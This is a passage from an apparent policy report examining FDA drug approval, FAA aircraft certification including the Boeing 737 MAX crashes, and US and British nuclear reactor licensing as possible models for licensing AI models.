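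The lag later reversed. *Regulatory Review of Novel Therapeutics* (Downing et al., 2012) examined drugs approved from 2001 to 2010. The FDA's median first review took 303 days, compared with 366 at the European agency, and about 64% of the drugs that both approved reached the United States first. A regulator with enough staff can therefore apply a strict evidence standard and still decide quickly.

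It is harder to tell whether the faster reviews were also less safe. The General Accounting Office's *Effect of User Fees on Drug Approval Times, Withdrawals, and Other Agency Activities* (2002) reported that the median approval time for standard new drugs fell from 27 months in 1993 to 14 in 2001. For safety reasons, companies withdrew 3.1% of the new drugs approved in the eight years before the change and 3.5% of those approved in the eight years after it. With so few withdrawals, the difference could easily be due to chance.

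*Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2008) estimated that earlier access to drugs under the fee law saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life. Even under the extreme assumption that faster review caused all the harm from drugs submitted under the law and later withdrawn, it estimated a loss of about 56,000 years of life.

But a deadline can distort a review even if speed in general does little harm. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with drugs approved at other times, and found that the first group was more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed the data, and the researchers corrected some of it but stood by the association. If the association is real, reviewers with unresolved doubts may tend to approve a drug as the deadline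 approaches, even when missing the deadline would not trigger automatic approval.

The painkiller Vioxx is the most prominent example of a drug whose harms emerged after approval. The FDA approved it in 1999 after a six-month priority review. In 2000 a trial of about 8,000 patients found more heart attacks among those taking Vioxx than among those taking an older painkiller, naproxen. The manufacturer, Merck, argued that naproxen might have protected the heart. The trial had no placebo group, so it could not show whether Merck was right. The FDA could not order a new warning at the time, so it had to negotiate one with Merck, which took until 2002.

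In 2004 a placebo-controlled trial finally showed clearly that Vioxx raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes, although it was designed to test whether the drug prevented growths in the bowel. Among roughly 2,600 patients, 46 of those taking Vioxx had a heart attack, stroke or similar event, compared with 26 of those taking a placebo. Merck withdrew the drug that September. The extra risk was about seven cases a year per thousand patients. A short trial can easily miss a risk that small, but it adds up to many cases across millions of users. *Risk of Acute Myocardial Infarction and Sudden Cardiac Death* (Graham et al., 2005) estimated that Vioxx had caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. In 2007 Congress gave the FDA power to require safety studies and new warnings after approval.

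### Looser evidence requirements in 2025 and 2026

For decades the FDA interpreted "adequate and well-controlled investigations" to mean at least two trials. In February 2026 its commissioner, Marty Makary, and a deputy, Vinay Prasad, announced that one would become the default, according to The Independent's *FDA will drop two-study requirement for new drug approvals* (2026). Congress had allowed approval on one trial plus confirmatory evidence since 1997, and in the five years before the announcement the agency had approved roughly 60% of first-of-a-kind drugs on a single study. *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals* (Kaplan, 2026) examined approvals from 2016 to 2024 and found that one had been the most common number of supporting studies since 2017.

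One reason to require a second trial is that it makes a useless drug much less likely to pass by chance. Mondaq's *FDA Announces A Single Pivotal Trial As The New Default Standard* gives that chance as 250 in 10,000 with one trial and about 6 in 10,000 with two, since 0.025 × 0.025 = 0.000625. Suppose companies test 1,000 drugs, of which 300 work, and that a trial detects a working drug 90% of the time. If one trial were required, 270 working drugs and about 18 useless ones would pass, so about 6% of the drugs that passed would be useless. Requiring two trials would cut this share to about 0.2%, but only 243 working drugs would pass.

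This calculation assumes that the trials are sound and independent. Makary and Prasad argued that two trials with the same bad design can both mislead, and that careful scrutiny of one good trial is worth more. They also want biological evidence about how the drug works. Deva Puranam, a critic quoted in European Pharmaceutical Review's *FDA policy sets new clinical trial requirements for drug approvals*, warned that the policy "creates space for outlier results to be mistaken for genuine breakthroughs." He suggested requiring a larger, more rigorous single trial, or enforceable studies after approval.

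The new policy may matter most for common diseases, where two trials had remained normal. The consultant Steven Grossman told BioSpace that the number of approvals based on one trial may not rise much, but that the presumption has changed. Companies used to argue that one trial was enough, whereas now the FDA must tell them when it wants another. The agency made this change by announcing it in a medical journal, without a change to the statute. A future AI regulator could likewise loosen or tighten a broadly worded evidence standard without returning to Congress.

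The FDA has also changed which products it reviews first. Makary introduced one-month reviews for drugs that serve "national interests", and in October 2025 the agency announced priority for generic drugs made in the United States. These criteria include industrial policy as well as medical need. In September 2026 the FDA launched a pilot that pairs drugmakers with research institutions to start human testing sooner (Wu, 2026, *FDA launches pilot program to speed up early US drug research*). When it sought comments on the idea in June, the agency proposed that qualified outside institutions help develop and review the plans for first human trials (RAPS, *HHS and FDA propose clinical trial reforms to expedite drug development*).

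### Why approval works for drugs

The FDA approves a defined product. The application must state what the drug contains and how the company makes it, and the company may not amend it to substitute a different drug. Trial results for one batch are therefore good evidence about later batches. The agency judges the drug for the uses on its label, at stated doses. Doctors may prescribe it for other purposes, so the protection is incomplete, but reviewers still have a definite question to answer. The Ada Lovelace Institute sees this focus on narrow uses as a limit of applying the FDA's approach to general-purpose AI.

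Trials can often measure outcomes patients care about, such as whether they live longer, and a comparison group shows what would have happened without the drug. Trials are much less informative about rare or slow harms. If none of 3,000 patients suffers a particular side effect, its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000.

Companies pay for this evidence because they cannot sell the drug without it. A single pivotal trial can cost $30 million to $150 million. The AI Now Institute argues that the FDA's control of market entry produced much of what we now know about how drugs work, because companies had to do the research before they could sell anything. The incentive weakens once sales begin, since a confirmatory trial can then only cost the company money or end its revenue from the drug. Congress therefore had good reason to let the FDA require such trials to start before approval.

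## How aircraft designs are certified, and the Boeing 737 MAX

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve an airliner before it can carry passengers, as the FDA must approve a drug. Unlike the FDA, it has a numerical guideline for how rare a disastrous failure must be, and it lets the manufacturer's employees make many of its official findings. Some proposals for licensing AI models copy the stages of the FAA's process.

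### From application to certificate

An airliner needs three approvals, under rules set out in eCFR's *Certification Procedures for Products and Articles*:

- A type certificate confirms that the design meets the safety rules.
- A production certificate confirms that the manufacturer can repeatedly build aircraft that match the approved design.
- An airworthiness certificate confirms that one finished aircraft matches the design and is safe to operate.

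Copies of an AI model are identical to the original, so an AI law would mainly need an equivalent of the type certificate.

A company applies to the FAA for a type certificate, and the FAA then decides the certification basis, the rules the design must meet. Under eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, these are normally the rules in force on the date of the application. An application for an airliner lasts five years, and a company that takes longer may have to meet newer rules. The company therefore knows what it must show before it spends billions on the design, and the FAA can still tighten its rules for later aircraft.

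If an aircraft design has a novel or unusual feature for which existing rules are inadequate, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Designation of applicable regulations* (2014), these must provide a level of safety equivalent to that of the ordinary rules. In 2007, for example, the FAA wrote special conditions for the large lithium-ion batteries in Boeing's 787. An AI regulator with a similar power could set requirements for a new kind of model without waiting for the legislature. But the FAA can judge equivalence because it has a body of accepted rules to compare with, which AI regulators do not yet have.

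The company then proposes how it will show that the design meets each rule, by test, by analysis or by comparison with an aircraft already in service. It carries out the plan on the ground, in simulators and in flight, and the FAA decides which results to check itself. Before issuing the certificate, the FAA must find that the design complies with the rules and that no feature makes it unsafe. The company bears the burden of proof, and the design is not approved automatically if the FAA takes too long to decide. A major programme typically takes about five years.

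### The one-in-a-billion guideline

Section 25.1309 of the airworthiness rules covers an aircraft's systems, such as its flight controls and electrical power. The more harm a failure could do, the rarer it must be. The rule describes the permitted frequencies in words such as "extremely improbable", and the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), a non-binding guidance document, attaches numbers to them:

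| Class of failure | Typical effect | Guideline per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | Slightly smaller safety margins or slightly more work for the crew | Up to about 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Significantly smaller margins, possibly injuries | Up to about 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Much smaller margins, or serious or fatal injuries to a few people | Up to about 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft | Up to about 1 in a billion |

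The last figure comes from British regulators, who worked it out in three steps for the supersonic airliner Concorde and for the national rules that followed:

1. In the 1960s they put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours.
2. They estimated that failures of aircraft systems caused a tenth of these accidents, so all such failures together should cause fewer than one per 10 million hours.
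3. Adding up every hazard on an aircraft proved impractical, so they assumed that it had no more than 100 possible catastrophic failures and gave each an equal share.

The calculation is 10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹, or one in a billion. The 0.1 was a rough estimate, and the 100 was assumed for convenience. The FAA adopted the one-in-a-billion figure in 1982 and has kept it since.

If 1,000 copies of an airliner each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, the fleet flies 75 million hours. A failure whose probability is exactly at the limit then has about a 7% chance of happening at least once. That fits the verbal definition of "extremely improbable", which is that nobody expects the failure in the life of the whole fleet.

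No company could confirm such a figure by flying, because it would need about 3 billion hours without the failure to be 95% confident that the rate was below one in a billion. Engineers instead measure how often individual parts fail and calculate how often a dangerous combination would occur. If each of two independent control channels fails once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. But if one failure in a thousand has a cause that disables both channels, such as a fire, both will fail together about once in 100 million hours, ten times as often as the limit allows.

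Because the result depends so heavily on failures being independent, the manufacturer must look for causes they might share. The rule also forbids any design in which a single failure leads to a catastrophe. Engineers must assume that any one part can fail on any flight, however reliable it is. This requirement is older than the billion-hour figure, and a company can't avoid it by calculating that such a failure is very unlikely.

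The method is usable because airlines and manufacturers know from decades of service how often a pump or sensor fails, and accident investigations have revealed many of the ways supposedly independent parts fail together. Regulators can also check the whole approach against aircraft safety records. The FAA kept the Concorde figures because aircraft designed with them, along with fail-safe design and engineering judgment, have proved acceptably safe. In 2019 a panel of regulators put the worldwide rate at one fatal airliner crash per 2.5 to 3 million flights over the previous five years.

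Calculated failure rates are much less reliable for a new technology. Boeing had calculated that a battery cell in the 787 would emit smoke less than once in 10 million flight hours. In January 2013, two batteries failed within two weeks, when the whole fleet had flown fewer than 100,000 hours. The FAA grounded the aircraft. Under FAA guidance, a calculated figure isn't enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

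The guidance also gives no failure rate for software or pilot errors. Exhaustive testing of complex systems may be impossible because nobody can list every state they could enter. The FAA instead accepts "development assurance", a disciplined process for setting requirements, checking that they are right and verifying that the system meets them. This is a duty of process, in the terms used earlier for diligence, and it applies where nobody can measure the result. The FAA considers it infeasible to calculate the probability of crew errors, so the manufacturer must show that pilots would recognise a problem and could reasonably be expected to deal with it in time.

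### Delegation to the manufacturer

Federal law allows the FAA to delegate examinations, tests and the issuing of certificates to qualified private people. Under an Organization Designation Authorization, a unit inside Boeing acts for the FAA. Boeing's ordinary engineers supply the evidence, and the unit's members decide whether it meets the rules. The members are Boeing employees, but they represent the government in this work. The FAA makes some decisions itself and supervises the rest.

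The FAA chooses what to delegate and can take it back, so this arrangement is not quite self-certification. But for a delegated item, a Boeing employee may be the only person who examines the evidence in detail before approval.

The main argument for delegation is that the manufacturer has most of the experts. View from the Wing's *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power To Declare New 737 MAX* (2026), an aviation blog post, reports that the FAA has roughly 400 certification engineers and Boeing has more than 40,000 engineers. In March 2019 the FAA's acting head told the Senate that doing all the work in-house would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. Most aviation authorities delegate too, and flying became much safer while they did so. But the FAA still needs enough expertise to choose which findings to make itself, and this was a problem with the 737 MAX.

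### MCAS and the two crashes

The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967. The MAX was its twelfth derivative, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Boeing gave it larger, more efficient engines and mounted them further forward, where they tended to push the nose up when it was already high. To counter this, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), software that pushed the nose down without a command from the pilots by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. The aircraft had two sensors measuring the angle at which the wing met the air, but MCAS used only one at a time.

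In October 2018 a mechanic in Indonesia fitted a refurbished sensor to a MAX owned by the airline Lion Air. The sensor gave false readings on the next flight, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down. A third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit told the crew to cut power to the stabiliser with two switches, and they landed safely. The captain recorded several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention the switches. The next day a different crew flew the same aircraft on Lion Air flight 610. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times before the aircraft hit the sea, killing all 189 people on board.

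The FAA ordered airlines to add instructions to the flight manual for dealing with unwanted stabiliser movement. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX fleet would suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. The FAA still let the aircraft fly while Boeing rewrote the software. On 10 March 2019 another false sensor reading triggered MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and all 157 people on board died, bringing the deaths in the two crashes to 346. The FAA grounded the MAX three days later, after many other authorities had done so.

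### How Boeing classed the hazard

Boeing classed an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as a major failure, two steps below catastrophic. The guideline for a major failure is no more than one in 100,000 flight hours, and the ban on single failures does not apply to it. Under that classification, the rules allowed MCAS to rely on one sensor. If Boeing had classed the failure as catastrophic, the same design would have broken the rules, however reliable the sensor was.

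The lower hazard class depended on Boeing's assumption that pilots would recognise the movement and correct it within about four seconds. But in a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's test pilots took more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic. When Boeing tested how pilots responded to MCAS moving the stabiliser, it did not simulate the other alarms that a failed sensor would set off. The crews of both aircraft that crashed had to find the cause amid several conflicting warnings.

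The Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), by a panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities, traced part of Boeing's assumption to the FAA's own guidance, which stated that a pilot would act immediately to relieve heavy forces on the controls. The pilots in the two crashes did not respond that way. A regulator can therefore apply its numerical limit correctly and still approve a dangerous design if the hazard is in the wrong class.

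### What the FAA did not know

Boeing designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, then during development extended it to low speeds and allowed it to move the stabiliser about four times as far. Christopher Hart, who chaired the joint review, described the result as "a much more aggressive system". The review found that some of the certification documents did not reflect these changes. It also found that the documents submitted to the FAA contained no evaluation of MCAS as one complete function, so a reader would have had to work out what the system did from several separate documents.

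Roll Call's *Probe faults Boeing over 737 Max details given to FAA before certification* (2019) summarised the panel as finding that Boeing had not adequately briefed regulators. The FAA office that oversaw Boeing also had too few specialists, and some of them had limited experience of key parts of the MAX. Because the office knew little about MCAS and had limited involvement, it could not independently judge the work Boeing proposed for certifying it.

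Boeing had a reason to play down MCAS, because it had marketed the MAX as an aircraft that existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. During certification, MCAS was dropped from the draft crew manual, so the FAA board that sets training requirements did not fully know about it and could not judge what pilots needed to learn. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS's extension to low speeds. A jury later acquitted one of the two of fraud.

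The FAA could refuse any design with an unsafe feature, even if the design met every specific rule. But that power was little use against a danger the agency did not know about. An AI regulator could face the same problem if a model kept changing after its developer described it.

### Approval as a changed version of an old design

Boeing asked the FAA to amend the 737's existing type certificate instead of applying for a new one. The rule for such changes, in eCFR's *Designation of applicable regulations*, requires the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects meet current rules. Parts can stay under older rules if the change does not affect them, or if meeting the current rules would be impractical or would add little to safety.

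The rules for the MAX therefore dated from various years between 1967 and the 2010s. For instance, the FAA accepted that the MAX did not have to meet parts of a newer crew-alert standard, which help pilots sort out several warnings at once.

This approach is reasonable because an older design has a long service record, while a new one may have unknown faults, and a full review of every improvement would discourage manufacturers from making any. The joint review found that the FAA had followed the changed-product process. The process worked for self-contained changes, but it did not adequately address the cumulative effect of many changes, how systems interact, or how pilots would cope. An AI law that let a developer test only what had changed since its last approved model could miss the same kinds of problems.

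The panel recommended that the FAA assess every change in the context of the whole aircraft, including its crew. It also wanted criteria for deciding when an old design can no longer support modern safety features and needs a new certificate. But a committee appointed by the Secretary of Transportation concluded in January 2020 that certifying the MAX as a new design would not have made it safer. That is plausible if Boeing would have made the same assumptions about pilots and given the FAA the same information either way.

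### Who was to blame, and whether delegation failed

The House committee blamed both Boeing and the FAA. JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure, faulty assumptions and a culture of concealment among the themes of the committee's report. The committee called the FAA's oversight "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture. The Democratic majority's staff wrote the report, but much of its criticism matches that of the joint review, whose members came from many governments.

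Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the certification had complied with the regulations. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft within five months proved that the regulatory system needed repair. Hart made the milder point that, as systems become more complex and interact in unforeseeable ways, complying with every rule does not necessarily make an aircraft safe.

The two inquiries differed more over delegation. The joint review held that the extent of delegation does not in itself make aircraft less safe, as long as the regulator is engaged and supervises properly. But it received reports of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and recommended that they be able to speak to FAA engineers without fear of punishment. In a 2016 internal survey of Boeing employees in this role, 39% of those who responded said they had perceived such pressure.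 The House committee regarded the role as a conflict of interest.

A regulator delegates work that looks routine and keeps work that looks dangerous, so it has to judge the danger before the detailed work is done. More honest or better-protected engineers would not fully solve this problem. MCAS looked fairly harmless in its original form. When the design changed, the FAA would have had to revisit that judgment, which required prompt disclosure from Boeing and staff who understood the significance of the change. Even with licensed independent evaluators, which some AI proposals include, the regulator would still need to know when to take a closer look.

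### The 2020 reform and Boeing's authority since

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. It kept delegation but attached new conditions:

- Manufacturers must tell the FAA about any system that can change the flight path without a command from the pilots, including how it can fail.
- The FAA must check the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings that depend on them.
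- The FAA must approve the people who act for it inside a manufacturer, and their managers may not interfere with that work.

The FAA's 2024 guidance carries out another part of the act, which calls for clear documentation of technical details, failures and the time pilots need to respond. The act also directed the FAA to reconsider how it certifies changed designs. As of August 2026, the rule still required the applicant to show that the change and the areas it affects comply.

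The act barred the FAA from certifying airliners after December 2022 unless they had a modern crew-alerting system. Two further versions of the MAX missed the deadline, and Congress exempted them in return for other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

The MAX returned to service in November 2020 with redesigned software. The FAA's review of the aircraft (2021) listed the reliance on a single sensor as the first safety issue and the repeated MCAS commands as the second. The new software compares both sensors, pushes the nose down only once for each high reading, and leaves the pilots enough control to override it.

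The FAA had also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for finished aircraft, in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. It planned to return this authority in 2023, but View from the Wing reports that the Transportation Department's inspector general found the FAA had not based the plan on objective criteria. For the 787, the FAA had relied on only three inspections. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX in flight, which halted the plan.

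A month later, an expert panel created by the 2020 act reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its delegated unit had reduced but not eliminated managers' opportunities to retaliate against the unit's members, for example over pay.

In May 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's overall delegation for three years. From September it let Boeing issue airworthiness certificates in alternate weeks, with FAA inspectors issuing them in the other weeks. According to the FAA (2026), both found comparable production quality over eight months. On 20 July 2026 Boeing regained the authority to certify all new MAX and 787 aircraft, while the FAA continued to inspect and audit the production line.

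The alternating weeks were a better test than three inspections, because they compared Boeing's findings with the FAA's on similar aircraft. But Boeing's staff knew about the comparison and may have been more careful than usual. The comparison also covered only whether each aircraft was well built and matched the approved design. It did not assess the design itself, which included MCAS on both of the MAX aircraft that crashed.

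## How nuclear reactors are licensed

The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 forbids anyone to build or operate a commercial nuclear reactor without a federal licence. By contrast, a drug company may make a new compound in its laboratory, and an aircraft manufacturer may build a prototype, without federal permission. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), led by five commissioners, decides on reactor applications. The applicant must show that the reactor will give the public "adequate protection", a phrase that Congress never defined.

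### Two routes to a licence

The law firm Orrick, in *NRC Issues New Licensing Pathway for Advanced Reactors* (2026), describes the established routes as two-step and one-step licensing. In the two-step process, set out in Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, the company first applies for a construction permit with a preliminary design and a site analysis, and later for an operating licence with the final design and a complete safety analysis. Nearly all of today's American reactors were licensed this way.

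Part 50 allows construction to start before every safety question is settled. In the 1950s three labour unions challenged the permit for a reactor near Detroit on this ground, arguing that regulators would find it hard to refuse an operating licence once the company had spent so much on the plant. The Supreme Court rejected the challenge in 1961, because the company was building at its own risk and the regulator had no authority to consider its investment. The reactor got its operating licence, and in 1966 some of its fuel melted, although no dangerous amount of radiation escaped. A developer that has spent hundreds of millions of dollars training a model could put similar pressure on an AI regulator. A statute could forbid the regulator from considering that spending.

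Part 52, which dates from 1989, lets a company apply for a combined licence to build and operate a reactor. The company can choose a design that the NRC has already certified, so nobody has to argue about it again at every site. The company may load fuel only after the NRC finds that the finished plant has met the acceptance criteria in the licence. The disadvantage is that the company must settle the design early and may need the NRC's approval to change it during construction.

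### Review, hearings and powers after licensing

The NRC's engineers do the main technical review. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a group of experts outside the NRC's staff, gives a second opinion. Anyone whose interests a licence may affect, such as a neighbour, can request a hearing before administrative judges, but must raise a specific objection and support it. Congress required a hearing on every construction permit, even if nobody objected. Drug law gives outsiders no comparable right to contest an approval before it is granted.

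Neighbours can also demand a hearing when a plant's owner wants to amend its licence. The Environmental Law Reporter's *San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace v. United States Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987) summarises a case in which the NRC let a Californian plant expand its fuel storage without first holding the hearing local people had requested. A federal appeals court ruled that the agency had broken its own regulations. The agency could have approved the change before a hearing only if it involved no significant hazards.

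A licence lasts up to 40 years, and the NRC can renew it. Throughout that time, the agency stations inspectors at the plant and can order changes, suspend the licence or revoke it. A backfit is a new safety requirement that the agency imposes on a plant it has already licensed. Backfits led to the main court rulings on whether cost may limit safety.

### Adequate protection and cost

The NRC must have "reasonable assurance" that a plant will provide adequate protection. In a 2009 dispute over the Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, the agency refused to equate reasonable assurance with 95% confidence or any other percentage. It treated reasonable assurance as a matter of technical judgment and compliance with its regulations.

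The leading case on cost is the D.C. Circuit's *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (1987), from the federal appeals court in Washington. Two years earlier, the NRC had adopted a rule that generally allowed a backfit only if it substantially increased safety and its benefits justified its cost. The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, argued that the NRC could never consider cost when deciding on a backfit. The court adopted neither position. It held that the act creates two levels of protection:

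- The NRC must require whatever adequate protection demands, regardless of cost. This applies both when it defines the standard and when it enforces it.
- The NRC may require more than adequate protection, but does not have to. Here it can weigh costs against benefits.

The court struck down the rule because the NRC had interpreted it as letting cost affect the definition of adequate protection. The court relied partly on a 1973 decision by the NRC's predecessor, which reasoned that "a specific nuclear power facility is no safer because it is needed". The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would let an AI model's benefits justify its risks. The court also said that adequate protection does not mean zero risk.

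The NRC rewrote the rule to exclude cost from any decision about adequate protection. The advocacy group sued again, demanding objective criteria for separating necessary precautions from optional ones. In *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989), the same court upheld the rule even though it lacked such criteria. The NRC therefore has considerable freedom to decide which precautions adequate protection requires, and it may be tempted to classify a precaution as optional if it thinks the cost is too high.

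After the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan, the NRC ordered American plants to prepare portable pumps and generators. It deemed these necessary for adequate protection, so it did not have to justify the cost. It treated filters for the vents of certain reactors as an optional improvement and never required them.

### How engineers estimate the risk of an accident

Early regulators assumed certain severe failures and required the plant to withstand them, without calculating how likely a serious accident was. The government's Reactor Safety Study introduced the first full method for estimating that risk in October 1975, according to the NRC's history *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*. Engineers call the method probabilistic risk assessment.

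The analysis starts with an event that could lead to an accident, such as a broken pipe or a loss of power from the grid. Engineers work out which safety systems must respond, and use the reliability of their parts to estimate how often each would fail. Suppose a plant loses grid power once in 30 years, all its emergency generators fail in one such case in 1,000, and in a tenth of those failures nobody restores power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of fuel damage by this route is 1/30 × 1/1,000 × 1/10, or about 3 in a million per year. Adding up the frequencies for all the routes gives the plant's core damage frequency. Engineers then estimate how much radiation would escape and how many people it would harm.

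As with aircraft, multiplying the failure probabilities of separate systems understates the risk if one cause can disable several of them. At Fukushima, the earthquake cut off grid power, and the tsunami it caused then flooded the backup generators.

The Union of Concerned Scientists found large unexplained differences between plants' risk assessments. Two plants in Tennessee had the same basic design and owner, but in the original calculations an accident was about 13 times as likely at one as at the other. Recalculation reduced the difference to a factor of two. A regulator that relied on the first figures could easily have focused on the wrong plant.

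### Three Mile Island and the 1986 safety goals

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. Misled by their instruments, the operators cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the reactor core melted. The containment building kept in most of the radiation. A similar valve had stuck open at an Ohio plant 18 months earlier, but the lesson had not reached the operators in Pennsylvania.

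After the Three Mile Island accident, the NRC demanded better training and control rooms, put resident inspectors at every operating plant and required workable plans for evacuating the surrounding area. The Shoreham plant on Long Island, which cost more than $5 billion, never entered commercial service, largely because local authorities insisted that the area could not be evacuated safely. The industry also created its own organisation to inspect plants and share reports of faults.

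Three Mile Island also renewed interest in risk assessment. Licensing reviews had concentrated on a sudden break in a large pipe, whereas the 1975 study had found that small leaks and human errors contributed heavily to the risk. Two official inquiries into the accident urged the NRC to explain how safe a reactor had to be. It answered in 1986 with two numerical objectives:

| | Early death from a reactor accident | Death from cancer caused by plant operation |
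|---|---|---|
| People considered | Average person within 1 mile of the plant | Population within 10 miles |
| Comparison risk, per year | Accidental death, about 5 in 10,000 | Cancer death, about 2 in 1,000 |
| Permitted share | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| Resulting goal, per year | About 5 in 10 million | About 2 in a million |

The first goal is 0.0005 × 0.001 = 0.0000005, or 5 in 10 million a year. Suppose a plant's core melts once in 10,000 years, the containment fails early in a tenth of those accidents, and each early failure gives a nearby resident a 1 in 30 chance of dying. The resident's risk is then about 3 in 10 million a year, which is within the goal.

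The NRC's safety goals compare nuclear risk with everyday dangers, so people can understand them without knowing anything about reactors. An AI law could set similar goals, but regulators would need a way to estimate the chance that a model causes a death. Such estimates are uncertain even for reactors. The NRC's advisory committee warned in 1987 that incomplete analysis and poor understanding of some physical processes prevented precise estimates.

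The goals are not binding, and the NRC does not license a reactor merely because a calculation meets them. It also requires several layers of protection in case the calculation is wrong, so a company can't omit the containment building by arguing that the core will almost never melt. Worldwide experience supports this caution. In roughly 20,000 reactor-years, five large commercial reactors have suffered core melts, at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Fukushima. That is about one melt per 4,000 reactor-years, compared with the NRC's common benchmark of one per 10,000, although the Chernobyl design would never have received an American licence.

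### The British safety case

Britain also requires a licence, but its regulator, the Office for Nuclear Regulation, prescribes fewer technical details. The operator must write a safety case that identifies what could go wrong, explains the precautions and gives evidence that they work. The regulator examines it and can refuse permission to build, operate or significantly modify the plant. The operator must keep the safety case up to date throughout the plant's life.

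The operator must also reduce risk until it is "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP. In *Edwards v. National Coal Board* (1949), an English court held that an employer may omit a precaution only if its burden is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. This is stricter than the Learned Hand formula, which requires a precaution only if it costs less than the harm it is expected to prevent.

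For example, a modification might prevent an accident that has a 1 in 100,000 chance of happening each year and would cause £10 billion of harm. The expected benefit is £100,000 a year, or £3 million over 30 years. Under Hand's formula, the operator could reject the modification if it cost £4 million. If "grossly disproportionate" means ten times the benefit, the operator must make the modification unless it costs more than £30 million. The law does not fix the multiple, and British regulators expect a higher one for graver risks.

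The British and American systems also place the burden of proof differently. Once an American plant provides adequate protection, the NRC generally has to justify requiring any further improvement, while a British operator must keep showing that further improvements would be grossly disproportionate to their safety benefit. But the ordinary British test takes cost into account from the start, whereas American law excludes it until a plant provides adequate protection.

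A safety case can become a formality. In 2006 a British military Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing 14 people. Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger because its writers assumed from the start that the aircraft was safe. By contrast, a British government taskforce concluded in 2025 that overcautious regulation had made nuclear projects needlessly slow and expensive.

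### NuScale's review and the cost of American reactors

The most familiar figure for the cost of a design review comes from NuScale, an American company developing small reactors, which said it spent over $500 million. Its application, submitted at the end of 2016, ran to about 12,000 pages, and the company made about two million more available for inspection. The NRC completed its technical review in August 2020, after 42 months, and issued the final certification in January 2023.

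The $500 million includes design and testing work that any careful company would have done, so only part of it is a cost of regulation. Approval also did not make the reactor competitive. NuScale's first customer, a group of utilities in the western United States, cancelled its project in November 2023 after the expected price of electricity had risen from $58 to $89 per megawatt-hour. NuScale had by then increased each reactor's output from 50 to 77 megawatts, so it needed a second approval, and that review took less than two years.

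Critics of the NRC have better evidence from the 1970s and early 1980s. The energy analyst Charles Komanoff found that the real construction cost of a nuclear plant more than doubled between 1971 and 1978, rising about twice as fast as that of a coal plant. He attributed much of the difference to tighter safety requirements. Backfits during construction were especially expensive because workers had to redo finished work. The head of an NRC reform group wrote in 1985 that backfitting had cost consumers billions of dollars and might sometimes have made plants less safe. The GAO, Congress's auditor, reported that NRC staff had sought changes without analysing their costs and benefits in detail, and that utilities believed they had to comply to win approval.

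Regulation explains only part of the increase in reactor costs. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered between 1974 and 1978, mostly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and interest rates rose. Philip Eash-Gates and colleagues at MIT estimated in 2020 that indirect costs, such as supervising workers, caused more than half of the cost increase from 1976 to 1987. They found that safety rules explained only part of the rise in the cost of containment buildings. These causes are hard to separate because a new safety rule can require more supervision.

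More recent projects also make it hard to blame licensing alone for delays and high costs. The NRC issued combined licences for 14 reactors, but companies completed only two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia. These were licensed in 2012 and due by 2017, but entered service in 2023 and 2024. They cost about $35 billion in total, against an original estimate of $14 billion. Regulation contributed. A rule on aircraft impacts, for example, led to a redesign of the outer building. But the builders also started with incomplete plans and received defective components, and their main contractor went bankrupt. France's Flamanville reactor, under a different regulator, was 12 years late. South Korea has kept costs much lower by repeatedly building similar reactors with experienced suppliers.

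### The reforms of 2024 to 2026

Congress created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) in 1974 to separate the regulation of nuclear power from its promotion. The NRC wrote in an old letter that the law gave it "only one mission", to assure adequate protection. The ADVANCE Act of 2024 also requires the agency to regulate efficiently and not unnecessarily limit nuclear energy or its benefits to society. Broadband Breakfast's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework* (2026) reports that the act also reduced licensing fees and allowed prizes for new technology.

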